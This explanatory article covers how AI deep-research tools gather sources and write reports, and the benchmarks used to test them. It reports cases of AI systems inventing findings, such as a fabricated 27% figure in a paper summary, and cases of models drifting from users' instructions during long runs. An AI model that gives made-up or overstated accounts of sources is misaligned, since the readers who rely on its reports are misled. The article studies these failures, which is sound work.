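# Pitfalls of AI-generated research reports: confident errors, missing sources and the cost of checking

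## What deep-research tools do and how their reports can mislead

Deep-research tools are AI systems that take a question, search the web over many steps, read the pages they find and write a long report with citations. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. People use them for background work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and to research purchases such as a car. The tools produce a report in minutes, while the same reading would take a person hours. The report can also contain errors that readers can't detect from the text alone, because an invented finding may look exactly like a real one.

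*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a small case of this. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change that he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what participants knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019.

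Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and he thinks a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem checked. Summarizing one paper is a simpler task than writing a deep-research report, and Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper's text or only its title. He finds the tools much better now. He almost never sees invented references, and when he finds a fault, it is usually that the summary overstates a real source. But errors in a deep-research report are harder for a reader to catch, because the report may condense hundreds of pages and the reader probably wrote none of them.

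### From question to report

In October 2026 Mikah Sargent, host of the podcast Hands-On AI, asked all four companies' tools the same question about installing a heat pump in a Sacramento house, including what rebates and tax credits were available and what to ask an installer. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed write-up, describes the test. Such a request passes through several stages before it becomes a report.

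The tool first draws up a plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions and then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the search begins. For the heat pump, a plan might have separate sub-tasks for the size of the system, the rebates, the tax credits and the choice of installer. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a model that works out which sub-tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for the result of another. The plan limits the report, because the tool may never search for local electricity prices if no sub-task covers them.

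The tool then searches and reads in a loop. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce this loop to three actions: search, fetch and stop. At each step, the model chooses its next action, including what to search for, based on the user's question and everything it has done and received so far. A search sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short excerpt from the page). A fetch opens one of those addresses and returns the text of the page. The loop runs until the model chooses to stop.

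In tests by Yu and colleagues on four sets of search problems, a model called MiroThinker-30B averaged 42 to 62 steps per task. Any of those steps can fail unnoticed. The model may rely on a snippet without opening the page it came from, or a site may block automated visitors and keep the model from reading the page.

As it reads, the model accumulates notes and page text. Google's tool keeps this material in a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, or word fragments, and uses a retrieval system to look up earlier passages when needed. Some tools, including Anthropic's, divide the work among several models (Willison, 2025). At the end, the model writes the report and adds the citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the whole process takes 5 to 30 minutes.

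Yu and colleagues write the last stage as a formula, r = f<sub>θ</sub>(q, D), where r is the report, q the question, D the pool of pages the tool gathered and θ the model's trained parameters. The parameters cause a good deal of trouble because they carry whatever the model absorbed in training, so the report never depends on the pages alone. When the outline calls for a figure that the pool does not contain, the model can supply one from memory, in a sentence that looks like those around it.

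A chatbot without web access works from that memory alone. It produces references the same way it produces the rest of its text, so it may cite a plausible title or web address that doesn't exist. An answer based on a single search gives the reader a few links to open. OpenAI's help page describes its ordinary search as a quick look at recent web information that returns a short summary with links, and Anthropic recommends its own research mode for questions that need five or more tool calls (separate uses of search or another tool). A deep-research report usually has far more evidence behind it than a single-search answer, but it also depends on many more choices about what to read and what to leave out. A patient user can follow some of these choices in ChatGPT's activity history.

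### The products since 2024

Google announced Deep Research on 11 December 2024 in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). The first version already had the editable plan, the repeated searches and the report with links. OpenAI released a tool of the same name on 2 February 2025. It ran on a version of OpenAI's o3 model trained on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Perplexity released its own Deep Research on 14 February and let people without a subscription run five queries a day, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). Two days later, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, wrote that the three products "all do effectively the same thing". Anthropic introduced a feature called Research on 15 April in *Claude takes research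 to new places* (2025).

Access to OpenAI's tool widened quickly. At first, only subscribers to the company's most expensive plan could use it, with up to 100 queries a month. By late April 2025, free accounts could run five queries a month on a lighter version.

Most later changes were to the sources the tools could search and the models that ran them. Google opened its research agent to outside developers in December 2025 (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presented two successors in April 2026, a fast one and a slower one that spends more computation on searching and revising. Both used the Gemini 3.1 Pro model and could draw on private databases as well as the web. Since February 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to restrict the search to sites they trust. Products without "research" in their names can now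 also produce something very like a research report. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a general agent with its own browser, and OpenAI advises using it for briefs and analyses, among other things (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*).

As of December 2026, ChatGPT runs deep research on OpenAI's latest models by default and keeps older ones as an option. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* lists the feature as available on all paid plans. These product names have stayed the same through several generations of models. ChatGPT's deep research ran on a version of o3 in early 2025 and runs on much stronger models today, so any test result is hard to interpret without knowing its date and which model was tested.

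### Kinds of failure

OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that the tool could invent facts or draw wrong inferences, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey uncertainty. It expected all of this to improve quickly. University of Sydney's *OpenAI's new 'deep research' agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025) reported that the tool had also missed major legal rulings and scientific updates in early tests. These complaints date from the product's first two weeks and don't show how often such failures happen now, but the kinds of failure are still recognisable. The table defines six of them, with examples from an imagined report on the Sacramento heat pump.

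| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A relevant source or finding exists but does not appear in the report | The local utility's own rebate is missing |
| Altered claim | The source is real and relevant, but the report's sentence differs from it in meaning | The page offers "up to $3,000"; the report gives the rebate as $3,000 |
| Fabricated citation | The reference or web address never existed | A link has the form of a utility company's address, but the company never had such a page |
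| Unsupported claim | The cited source neither states nor implies the claim, or the claim needs a source and has none | A price for the installation carries a link to a page about tax credits |
| Unwarranted confidence | The wording is surer than the evidence allows | One installer's estimate appears as the going rate |
| One-sidedness | Good sources disagree, and the report gives mainly one side | The section on running costs relies on manufacturers alone |

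The categories overlap somewhat. Strictly speaking, a source never supports an altered claim, but the distinction is useful because a reader can find the real passage that was altered and compare it with the claim. In Illingworth's case, the year 2019 was an alteration of 2018, whereas the 27% did not come from any passage. The overclaims he meets now, such as a correlation reported as a cause, are alterations. One-sidedness often consists of omissions that all favor the same side. Unwarranted confidence is a fault of wording, and even a true sentence can have it.

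Yu and colleagues looked for the causes in the logs of each run. They read a sample by hand, developed categories from it, and used a language model to help apply them to the rest. Several categories explain omissions: the model stops too early, relies on snippets, sends vague queries or overlooks useful evidence that a search has already returned. Unsupported claims can come from synthesis hallucination, in which the model fills a gap in the evidence with its own material. In another category, sources conflict and the model relies on the earliest or most prominent one without cross-checking, which can make a report one-sided. Yu and colleagues also describe goal drifting, a failure outside the six in the table, in which the model gradually stops following the user's instructions during a long run. Of the two report-writing systems they studied, one suffered mainly from goal drifting and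 the other mainly from synthesis hallucination, so a tool's design and underlying model seem to affect which faults its users encounter.

### Supported and true

A claim is supported if the cited source states or clearly implies it, but the source may be wrong. Suppose a report gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and cites a local newspaper article. The article does give 1931, but the journalist swapped two digits, and the council's records show that the bridge opened in 1913. The claim is supported but false, and a reader who checks the citation will accept it. If the report had given 1913 and cited the same article, the claim would have been true but unsupported, and the reader would have objected to it.

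Citations therefore give readers less assurance than some marketing implies. Anthropic's 2025 announcement offered "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". OpenAI is more careful in its guide *Deep research* (2025, last updated September 2026), which says that citations help users trace claims but that users should still review the sources themselves, especially before making decisions or publishing. Even that review will not expose a rumour that a source repeats as fact. To catch it, a reader needs a second source that does not depend on the first.

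### Three kinds of question

The risk of each failure depends a good deal on the question. A straightforward question, such as whether a particular heat pump qualifies for a particular rebate on a given date, has one agreed answer that anyone can check once they have it. It can still be hard to answer, because the answer may be on the fortieth page that a tool opens.

A question is obscure if few reliable pages address it, or if a tool can reach only a few of them. For example, what installers charge in one part of Sacramento may be obscure if they give prices only by telephone. A question is contested if informed people or good sources disagree about the answer. Whether the heat pump will repay its cost is likely to be contested, because the answer depends on assumptions about future energy prices and how long the equipment will last.

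The Sacramento request contains all three kinds of question, and its report would present the answers in the same even tone. A question can also belong to two kinds at once. For example, the opening date of a bridge has a single correct value, but it is obscure if the only record of it is in an archive that nobody has scanned.

Yu and colleagues make a related distinction between deep search, which looks for a specific fact, and deep research, which reconciles many sources in a long report. Deep search is much easier to score because the tester needs only an answer key, and no such key exists for a report on a contested question.

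### Model judges

Grading long reports by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output. They write instructions and a set of categories, give these to the judge with the output and any other material it needs, and collect its verdicts. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge.

Their deep-search tests allow a rough check on the judge, GPT-5, because those problems have known answers. For MiroThinker-30B on the BrowseComp test set, the judge found no error in 17% of the runs, and 17% of the final answers were correct. For GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS, it found no error in only 19% of the runs, although 41% of the answers were correct. The judge may still have been right in the second case, since a careless search can arrive at the right answer. But a clean verdict and a correct answer are separate measurements,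 and only the verdict is available for full reports.

GPT-5 also ran one of the two report-writing systems that it graded. A judge built on the same model as the system it grades may miss the same kinds of errors, and could accept a false statement because the training data of both contained it. Without the text of the cited page, a judge can assess only whether a sentence is plausible, and Illingworth's 27% was plausible enough that he doubts he would have noticed it in anyone else's paper.

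## Why questions with one checkable answer go well

When a question has one agreed answer, a deep-research tool can check a possible answer against the question before it writes anything. Current tools answer most such questions correctly, including many that need dozens of searches. Their scores on open-ended reports are lower and harder to interpret.

### Finding and confirming an answer

A user might ask which winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry was born in an African capital and taught a future prime minister in the 1940s. The question contains no name to search for, so the tool has to start with whichever condition gives a short list of candidates.

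A sensible first query is "chemistry Nobel laureates born in Africa". The results include Ahmed Zewail, Michael Levitt and Dorothy Hodgkin. The tool can rule out Zewail because he was born in Damanhur, which is not a capital. Levitt was born in Pretoria, one of South Africa's three capitals, but a biography rules him out because he was born in 1947. That leaves Hodgkin, who was born in Cairo. A second query, on Hodgkin's students, turns up Margaret Thatcher, who studied chemistry at Oxford in the 1940s. The tool can then confirm the connection in a biography of Thatcher. Hodgkin meets every condition, so the search can end.

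A strong model can probably answer this question from memory. Harder questions involve less famous people and longer lists, but the procedure is the same. Each condition gives the tool a quick way to reject a wrong candidate. If a wrong candidate has a one in ten chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions are independent, its chance of meeting four of them is one in 10,000. Real conditions overlap, so the protection is weaker. Still, a tool that settled on Levitt too early would have a good chance of detecting the error, because almost any page about him gives his birth year.

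The tool can also use the conditions to decide when to stop. Once it has confirmed that Hodgkin meets all of them, reading fifty more pages is unlikely to change the answer. If nobody on the list met them, it would have to keep looking. This works because the question has only one answer. A request for every chemistry laureate born in Africa is harder to finish, because the tool can verify each name it has found but can't use those names to determine whether another is missing.

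Repetition also helps. Encyclopedias, biographies and the Nobel Prize's website all give Hodgkin's birthplace, so a page with the wrong city would stand out. Suppose five pages each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.9%, and the wrong pages would also have to give the same wrong city to mislead the tool. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, the risk would still be 10%, however many the tool read. Facts about famous people usually have several independent sources, whereas a figure that appears on hundreds of sites may come from a single press release.

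### Training on right answers

Developers can also train a model on such questions without anyone reading its work. The model attempts a question many times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and training makes the choices that led to a match more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for its first deep-research tool. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, contrasts its tasks with closed-ended ones whose solutions a deterministic algorithm can check. In practice, a language model often compares the answers because a right answer can be worded in more than one way, but matching a name to a key is much easier than judging a report.

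This kind of reward depends only on the final answer, so a careless search that happens to reach the right name gets the same reward as a thorough one. It also doesn't teach a model to cite the right page or mention a serious objection. To train those habits, a developer needs to score the whole report, usually with a model judge that makes its own errors.

### Scores on BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is the best-known test of this kind of search. Its question writers started from a fact and described it through conditions that each fit many people, places or events. Somebody who starts with Hodgkin can write the Nobel question in a few minutes, but a reader who has only the question must search a large field to find her, even though each candidate is quick to check.

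The top scores are now above 90%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, reports 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published benchmark results, lists more than a hundred systems. The table gives a selection from its October 2026 listing.

| System | BrowseComp score | Reported | Set-up |
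|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 93.3% | June 2026 | Several agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (OpenAI) | 92.2% | July 2026 | Four agents in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 91.5% | September 2026 | One agent |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 91.2% | July 2026 | Open weights, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.8% | July 2026 | One agent, up to 10 million tokens |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.9% | February 2026 | Search, browsing and Python |
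| AREX-2 (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | 84.0% | September 2026 | Open weights, 27 billion parameters |

In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 77.9%, so the top scores rose by well over ten points in less than a year. Smaller models have improved too. AREX-2 is about the size of MiroThinker-30B, which got only 17% of its BrowseComp answers right in tests by Yu and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because AREX-2 may take up to 1,500 turns on a question, and more turns can make up for a weaker model. During those turns, AREX-2 gets no feedback on whether it is right and relies on its own confidence in an answer.

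Developers reported most of these figures about their own models, but outside tests have come close to them. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran BrowseComp in August 2026 with four search providers and several search limits. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns. The 95% confidence range was 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes Anthropic's own figure.

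An error rate of about 9% on questions designed to be hard suggests that the best systems make fewer errors on ordinary lookups, but it is much weaker evidence about reports. BrowseComp grades only the final short answer, so a system can score well with bad citations or none. Every question is also guaranteed to have exactly one answer. That guarantee is missing when a user asks whether a heat pump will pay for itself.

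### Consistency on easy questions

Scores from a single try can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter test, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

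Those five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but didn't apply it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The exam probably understates how reliably the models look up facts. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, 73% of the wrong answers came from problems of visual perception, and the models had no search tools. Even so, small error rates matter in a long report. If each fact has a 97% chance of being right, a user who asks for one fact faces a 3% risk of error, but a report with 100 separate facts would contain three errors on average and have about a 5% chance of containing none. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 97% comes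 from a different task and errors in a real report tend to cluster.

### Open-ended tasks

*DRACO* includes a task that has no single correct answer. It asks for an analysis of industrial automation in Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, covering market size, robots per 10,000 workers, the effect of government policy, the contracts that Siemens and ABB have won on two large building projects, and three practical implications for a sales representative. A tool can look up some of this, but market-size estimates often differ because analysts count different things, and a contract's value may not be public. The task also has no fixed point at which the research is complete and no answer key for the three implications.

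The benchmark has 100 such tasks in ten domains. They began as requests that people made to Perplexity's Deep Research in September and October 2025. A language model removed personal details, made the requests more specific and often widened their scope, so the final versions are longer and more demanding than the originals. Experts including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts then wrote the grading criteria with a model's help. Each task has 39.3 criteria on average. About half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations.

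For each criterion, a model judge decides whether the report meets it. Each criterion i has a weight w<sub>i</sub>, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

score = max(0, min(1, Σ m<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> / Σ max(0, w<sub>i</sub>))) × 100%

A report might be graded on three criteria, two for facts it should state (worth 20 and 10 points) and one for an error it should avoid (worth −10). If the report states the first fact, leaves out the second and makes the error, it scores (20 − 10) / 30, or 33%.

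The results below are from February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 64.6% | 90.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.9% | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 56.2% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 51.5% | 87.1% |
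| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 42.1% | 65.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7% | 42.5% | 58.1% |

Nearly all of the accuracy criteria name a fact that the report should state correctly, and a report loses the same points for omitting the fact as for getting it wrong. A factual accuracy of 67.9% therefore does not mean that a third of the report's statements were false. Citation quality mostly measures whether the report cites primary sources, not whether each link supports its sentence. Every system in the table scored higher on presentation than on accuracy. The gap was 32 points for Gemini Deep Research, so a reader who judged its reports by their polish would have overestimated their accuracy.

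Perplexity built this benchmark and came first on it. The HBS AI Institute lists one author, Jeremy Yang, as from Harvard Business School and the others as from Perplexity. The tasks resemble what Perplexity's customers ask for, and some rivals were not tested in their strongest versions. The OpenAI tools ran on models from June 2025, and Claude ran as an ordinary model with search because Anthropic did not offer its research mode to developers. Other choices made the test harder for Perplexity. The sample came from requests where users had reacted badly to Perplexity's answers, and whenever its tool scored above 90% on a task, the experts had to revise the criteria. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which vendor is best today.

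The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. The leading system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This makes later results hard to compare with the original ones. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in June, lists 77.7% for a newer Anthropic model and 73.2% for MiniMax M3, which MiniMax tested itself with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Both are higher than 70.5%, and newer models may well write better reports, but changing the judge alone can move a score by 25 points. Steel.dev warns against comparing scores from different judges.

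Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp and 59.8% on *DRACO*, which shows that a model can be very good at finding a hidden fact and still miss much of what experts want in a report. The 24-point difference has no exact meaning, because the two percentages measure different things and the model had a larger token budget on BrowseComp.

The type of question doesn't fully explain the scores. Perplexity's tool, running on Opus 4.6, scored 90.2% on the legal tasks but only 58.1% on the "Needle in a Haystack" tasks, which sound closest to a lookup. Each of those tasks had about 30 criteria, so finding the right fact earned only part of the score. The legal tasks may have gone well because statutes and rulings give a tool definite text to check against, but the benchmark did not test that explanation.

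Other tests of open-ended work have produced low scores. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects results from several benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench II, which takes its criteria from expert reports. On that benchmark, six commercial tools scored between 33% and 40% on recall of information. Most of them ran on models from 2025.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research systems on 50 PhD-level questions in English. One of them, Smolagents Open Deep Research, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, as did Perplexity's leading system. Smolagents scored 4.78 on the citation measure and Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.03, because both rarely tied their claims to particular sources.

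## How relevant sources are left out

In February 2025 Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, asked OpenAI's deep-research tool for a report on a friend's industry. His long, detailed prompt asked for the major players, the supply chain and the customer segments. The report, which he describes in his article *Deep Research and Knowledge Value*, answered all his questions but left out a major company in the supply chain. The company is not a well-known brand. It is privately owned, so it files no reports for stock market investors, and Thompson says it has "barely even a webpage".

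Thompson caught the omission because he knew something about the industry from his friend. Most readers would have had no reason to suspect it. An omission is harder to spot than a false claim because there is no sentence to look up. A list of six suppliers looks complete whether the industry has six or seven. Checking the citations doesn't help, since each one may support its sentence. Thompson says such a report gives readers "the illusion of knowledge". To find the gap, they need something from outside the report, such as an expert, a second search or an estimate of how many sources are missing.

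### Recall against expert lists

Researchers can measure omissions if experts have already compiled a list of relevant sources. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of that list that a tool finds:

recall = listed sources that the tool found / all listed sources

Precision is the share of the tool's sources that are relevant. A tool can usually raise its recall by returning more sources, but this lowers its precision somewhat.

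Systematic reviews can help show which sources an AI tool leaves out, because reviewers try to find every study that meets a set of written criteria. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports a test of ChatGPT on studies of dental implants. Reviewers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, by hand and kept 23 studies. ChatGPT kept 13, of which 11 were relevant. It took 19 minutes, while two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* includes a case that compares Elicit, an AI tool for finding papers, with a breast reconstruction review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine. Elicit found 12 of the review's 41 studies and four others that the reviewers should have included but missed, so it found 16 of 45 relevant studies.

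*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested more recent tools. It started from a 2006 review that had collected measurements, from 19 papers, of how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. It asked seven tools, five times each, to find up to 20 original papers on the subject from before 2005. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models. The surveys cite 3,815 papers in total, or about 53 each. *TaxoBench* gave its seven tools only the topic of each survey.

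| Subject | Listed sources | Tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium binding | 19 | Claude Opus 4.8, research mode | 53.7% (mean of five runs) |
| Calcium binding | 19 | GPT-5.5, deep research | 38.9% (mean of five runs) |
| Calcium binding | 19 | Edison, a literature-search agent | 29.5% (mean of five runs) |
| Dental implants | 23 | ChatGPT deep research | 47.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | Elicit | 35.6% |
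| Language models | 3,815 | OpenAI o3 | 20.9% |
| Language models | 3,815 | Gemini | 15.2% |
| Language models | 3,815 | Perplexity | 6.6% |

The subjects and lists differ too much to rank tools across the whole table. Even on one task, results vary a lot between runs. Opus 4.8 found 7 of the 19 calcium papers in its worst run and 14 in its best, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7. Someone who runs a tool once can't tell whether it was a good or bad run. Newer tools did only a little better on the language-model surveys. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three current tools, the highest recall was 25.1%. The tools had raised recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

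Other benchmarks count findings instead of sources. For *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) turned 132 expert review articles into research tasks and derived 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from their contents. They told the tools not to consult the articles. In November 2025, OpenAI's tool, running on o3, had the highest information recall (40.0%) and the highest total score (45.4%). Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, an undated leaderboard for a slightly smaller version of the test, lists a top total score of 56.1%. Recall is probably lower, because the total also includes presentation, on which most tools in the original test scored above 80%.

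For newer models there is *DRBench Pro*, whose October 2026 results use criteria drawn from Wikipedia. Its researchers started from one article, followed links up to three steps out, and treated each link as a fact that a good report might contain. Breadth (B) measures how well a report covers the main directions of the topic, and depth (D) measures how far it follows them. The overall score for a task is

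S = √(B × D)

Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%. Grok's reports averaged about 1,700 words. Those from Perplexity's deep-research model averaged about 9,000 words and scored 46.1%, so length is a poor sign of completeness. In the calcium test, Edison's reports were about twice as long as those from Opus 4.8, but Edison found far fewer of the papers.

These percentages depend on what the testers decided a report should contain. Claude Opus 4.8 built the Wikipedia test. When the researchers had Kimi K2.6 build a comparable version, Opus 5 still came first on the ten tasks they tried, but it scored 40.2%, compared with 56.8% on the corresponding original tasks.

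Expert reference lists are imperfect too. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a model judge assessed papers that human authors had cited and rated only 51% of them at least moderately relevant. Authors also cite foundational papers and credit software, and a tool that leaves these out may not have missed much. If only about half of a survey's references are relevant to its topic, then o3, which found 20.9% of all references, found at best 41% of the relevant ones, assuming that everything it found was relevant.

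People don't find everything with one search either. *BibliZap* reran the PubMed queries from 66 systematic reviews and found that they returned, on average, 75% of the studies those reviews had included. That is a better comparison for an AI tool than 100%, although it takes people a lot of work to reach, since the median query left 1,889 articles to screen.

### Where a source is lost

The run logs that Yu and colleagues studied help explain why a source is missing, which a recall figure doesn't, though the logs come from small models. The researchers ran MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini on the same software, MiroFlow, with only basic search and reading tools. Each model attempted 100 problems from BrowseComp, 100 from its Chinese-language counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, 103 from GAIA (a test of multi-step questions) and 100 from XBench-DS (a Chinese test of repeated searching). GPT-5 then judged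 what had gone wrong in each run. The table gives MiroThinker's count before the slash and GPT-5-mini's after it.

| Judge's verdict | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 17 / 14 | 45 / 27 | 64 / 53 | 72 / 19 |
| Weak queries | 47 / 41 | 25 / 20 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Relied on snippets | 17 / 20 | 9 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 0 |
| Kept following irrelevant pages | 9 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
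| Stopped too early | 4 / 20 | 1 / 38 | 12 / 41 | 1 / 75 |
| Overlooked evidence it had retrieved | 12 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 2 |

MiroThinker's counts for the two BrowseComp sets add up to 106 and 96 instead of 100, so small differences in the table mean little. Both models are also far behind current products. GPT-5-mini answered 15% of the BrowseComp problems correctly, while the best systems now exceed 90%. The logs are useful for understanding how sources get lost, but not for estimating how often today's tools lose them.

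A tool can miss relevant sources because of how it words its query. If a Sacramento utility calls its heat pump rebate an "electrification incentive", a search for "heat pump rebate" may never bring up the page, and the results won't show that a different phrase would have worked. Weak queries were the most common failure on BrowseComp for both models. Yu and colleagues count a query as weak if it is too broad, badly aimed, or barely changed after earlier attempts have failed.

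Following a paper's references leads to related papers whatever terms they use. The tool *BibliZap* does this automatically. Adding its top 500 results to the PubMed queries raised average recall from 75% to 91%. Adding all its results raised recall to 97% but left reviewers with a median of 8,422 articles to screen. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* describes a deep-research pipeline that starts from a full paper and repeatedly expands its bibliography. The pipeline's recall was about ten times that of an ordinary search.

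A search engine can't find a page that is missing from its index, the collection of pages it has stored. Thompson's missing company had published so little that there was almost nothing to index. But a missing source is often in the index. Elicit failed to identify 21 studies from the Cochrane review, although all 21 were in Semantic Scholar, the database of papers Elicit searches.

A tool may open only the first few results and so miss relevant sources that are in the index but rank lower. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared PubMed, ChatGPT-5, Consensus, Elicit and Scite on four topics in cardiology, with about ten articles per query. Four published reviews on the same topics used 59 primary references, and 26 of these appeared in none of the five tools' results. A cut-off score can also exclude a relevant source. Elicit dropped one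 breast reconstruction study that met every criterion because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8.

### Blocked and paywalled pages

Once a page appears in the results, the tool still has to open it, but many websites block automated visitors, for example with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs). Yu and colleagues counted such blocks in MiroThinker's logs.

| Problem set | Total steps | Blocked steps | Share |
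|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4,666 | 392 | 8.4% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 6,170 | 437 | 7.1% |
| XBench-DS | 4,376 | 268 | 6.1% |
| GAIA | 4,362 | 30 | 0.7% |

The total includes searches as well as page visits, so the share of page visits that failed must have been higher. Dead links were rare by comparison, with 42 in nearly 20,000 steps.

When a page is blocked, the model may still find another copy or get the same fact elsewhere. On GAIA, only 28% of MiroThinker's steps were free of technical errors, mostly because it kept choosing the wrong tool, such as a general web search where it needed a specialised one. It still got 63% of the answers right. Recovery is easier for a fact that many pages repeat than for a local price list that exists on one site.

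The effect of paywalls is harder to measure. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, warn that tools which can't read paywalled papers may favour open-access ones. In the calcium test by Romanov and colleagues, 63% of the real papers that the tools cited were publicly accessible, and 91% of those cited by Edison were. Of the 21 studies Elicit missed, 14 were not open access. These figures are consistent with a bias towards open-access papers, but measuring its size would require knowing the open-access share of all the relevant papers. Paywalled papers do get into reports, since they made up the other 37% of the citations in the calcium test. But a tool may have read only the free abstract of such a paper, in which case the report would cite the paper but lack details from its full text.

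### Pages the tool finds but doesn't use

A tool that relies on the snippet in a search result may miss a relevant passage further down the page. This happened in 17 of MiroThinker's BrowseComp runs and 20 of GPT-5-mini's. *DRBench Pro* shows more clearly how many pages go unopened, because it tested seven models on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with no paywalls or blocked pages. On average, Qwen3.8 Max found 74 different pages per task and opened pages about 30 times. GLM 5.2 found 119 pages and opened about 28, while Gemma 4 31B found 55 and opened about 9. Many of the unopened pages were probably irrelevant, and opening more pages doesn't guarantee a better report. Qwen3.7 Plus opened more pages than DeepSeek V4 Flash (24 against 17) but scored lower (36.1% against 42.6%).

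Stopping early also leaves out sources, because the tool never reaches the pages that later searches would have found. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 41 GAIA problems and 75 XBench-DS problems, while MiroThinker did so on 12 and 1, so the frequency depends heavily on the model. An early stop may do no harm when a question has one answer, because the tool may already have found it. But if a tool researching an industry stops after finding six suppliers, its report will leave out the seventh.

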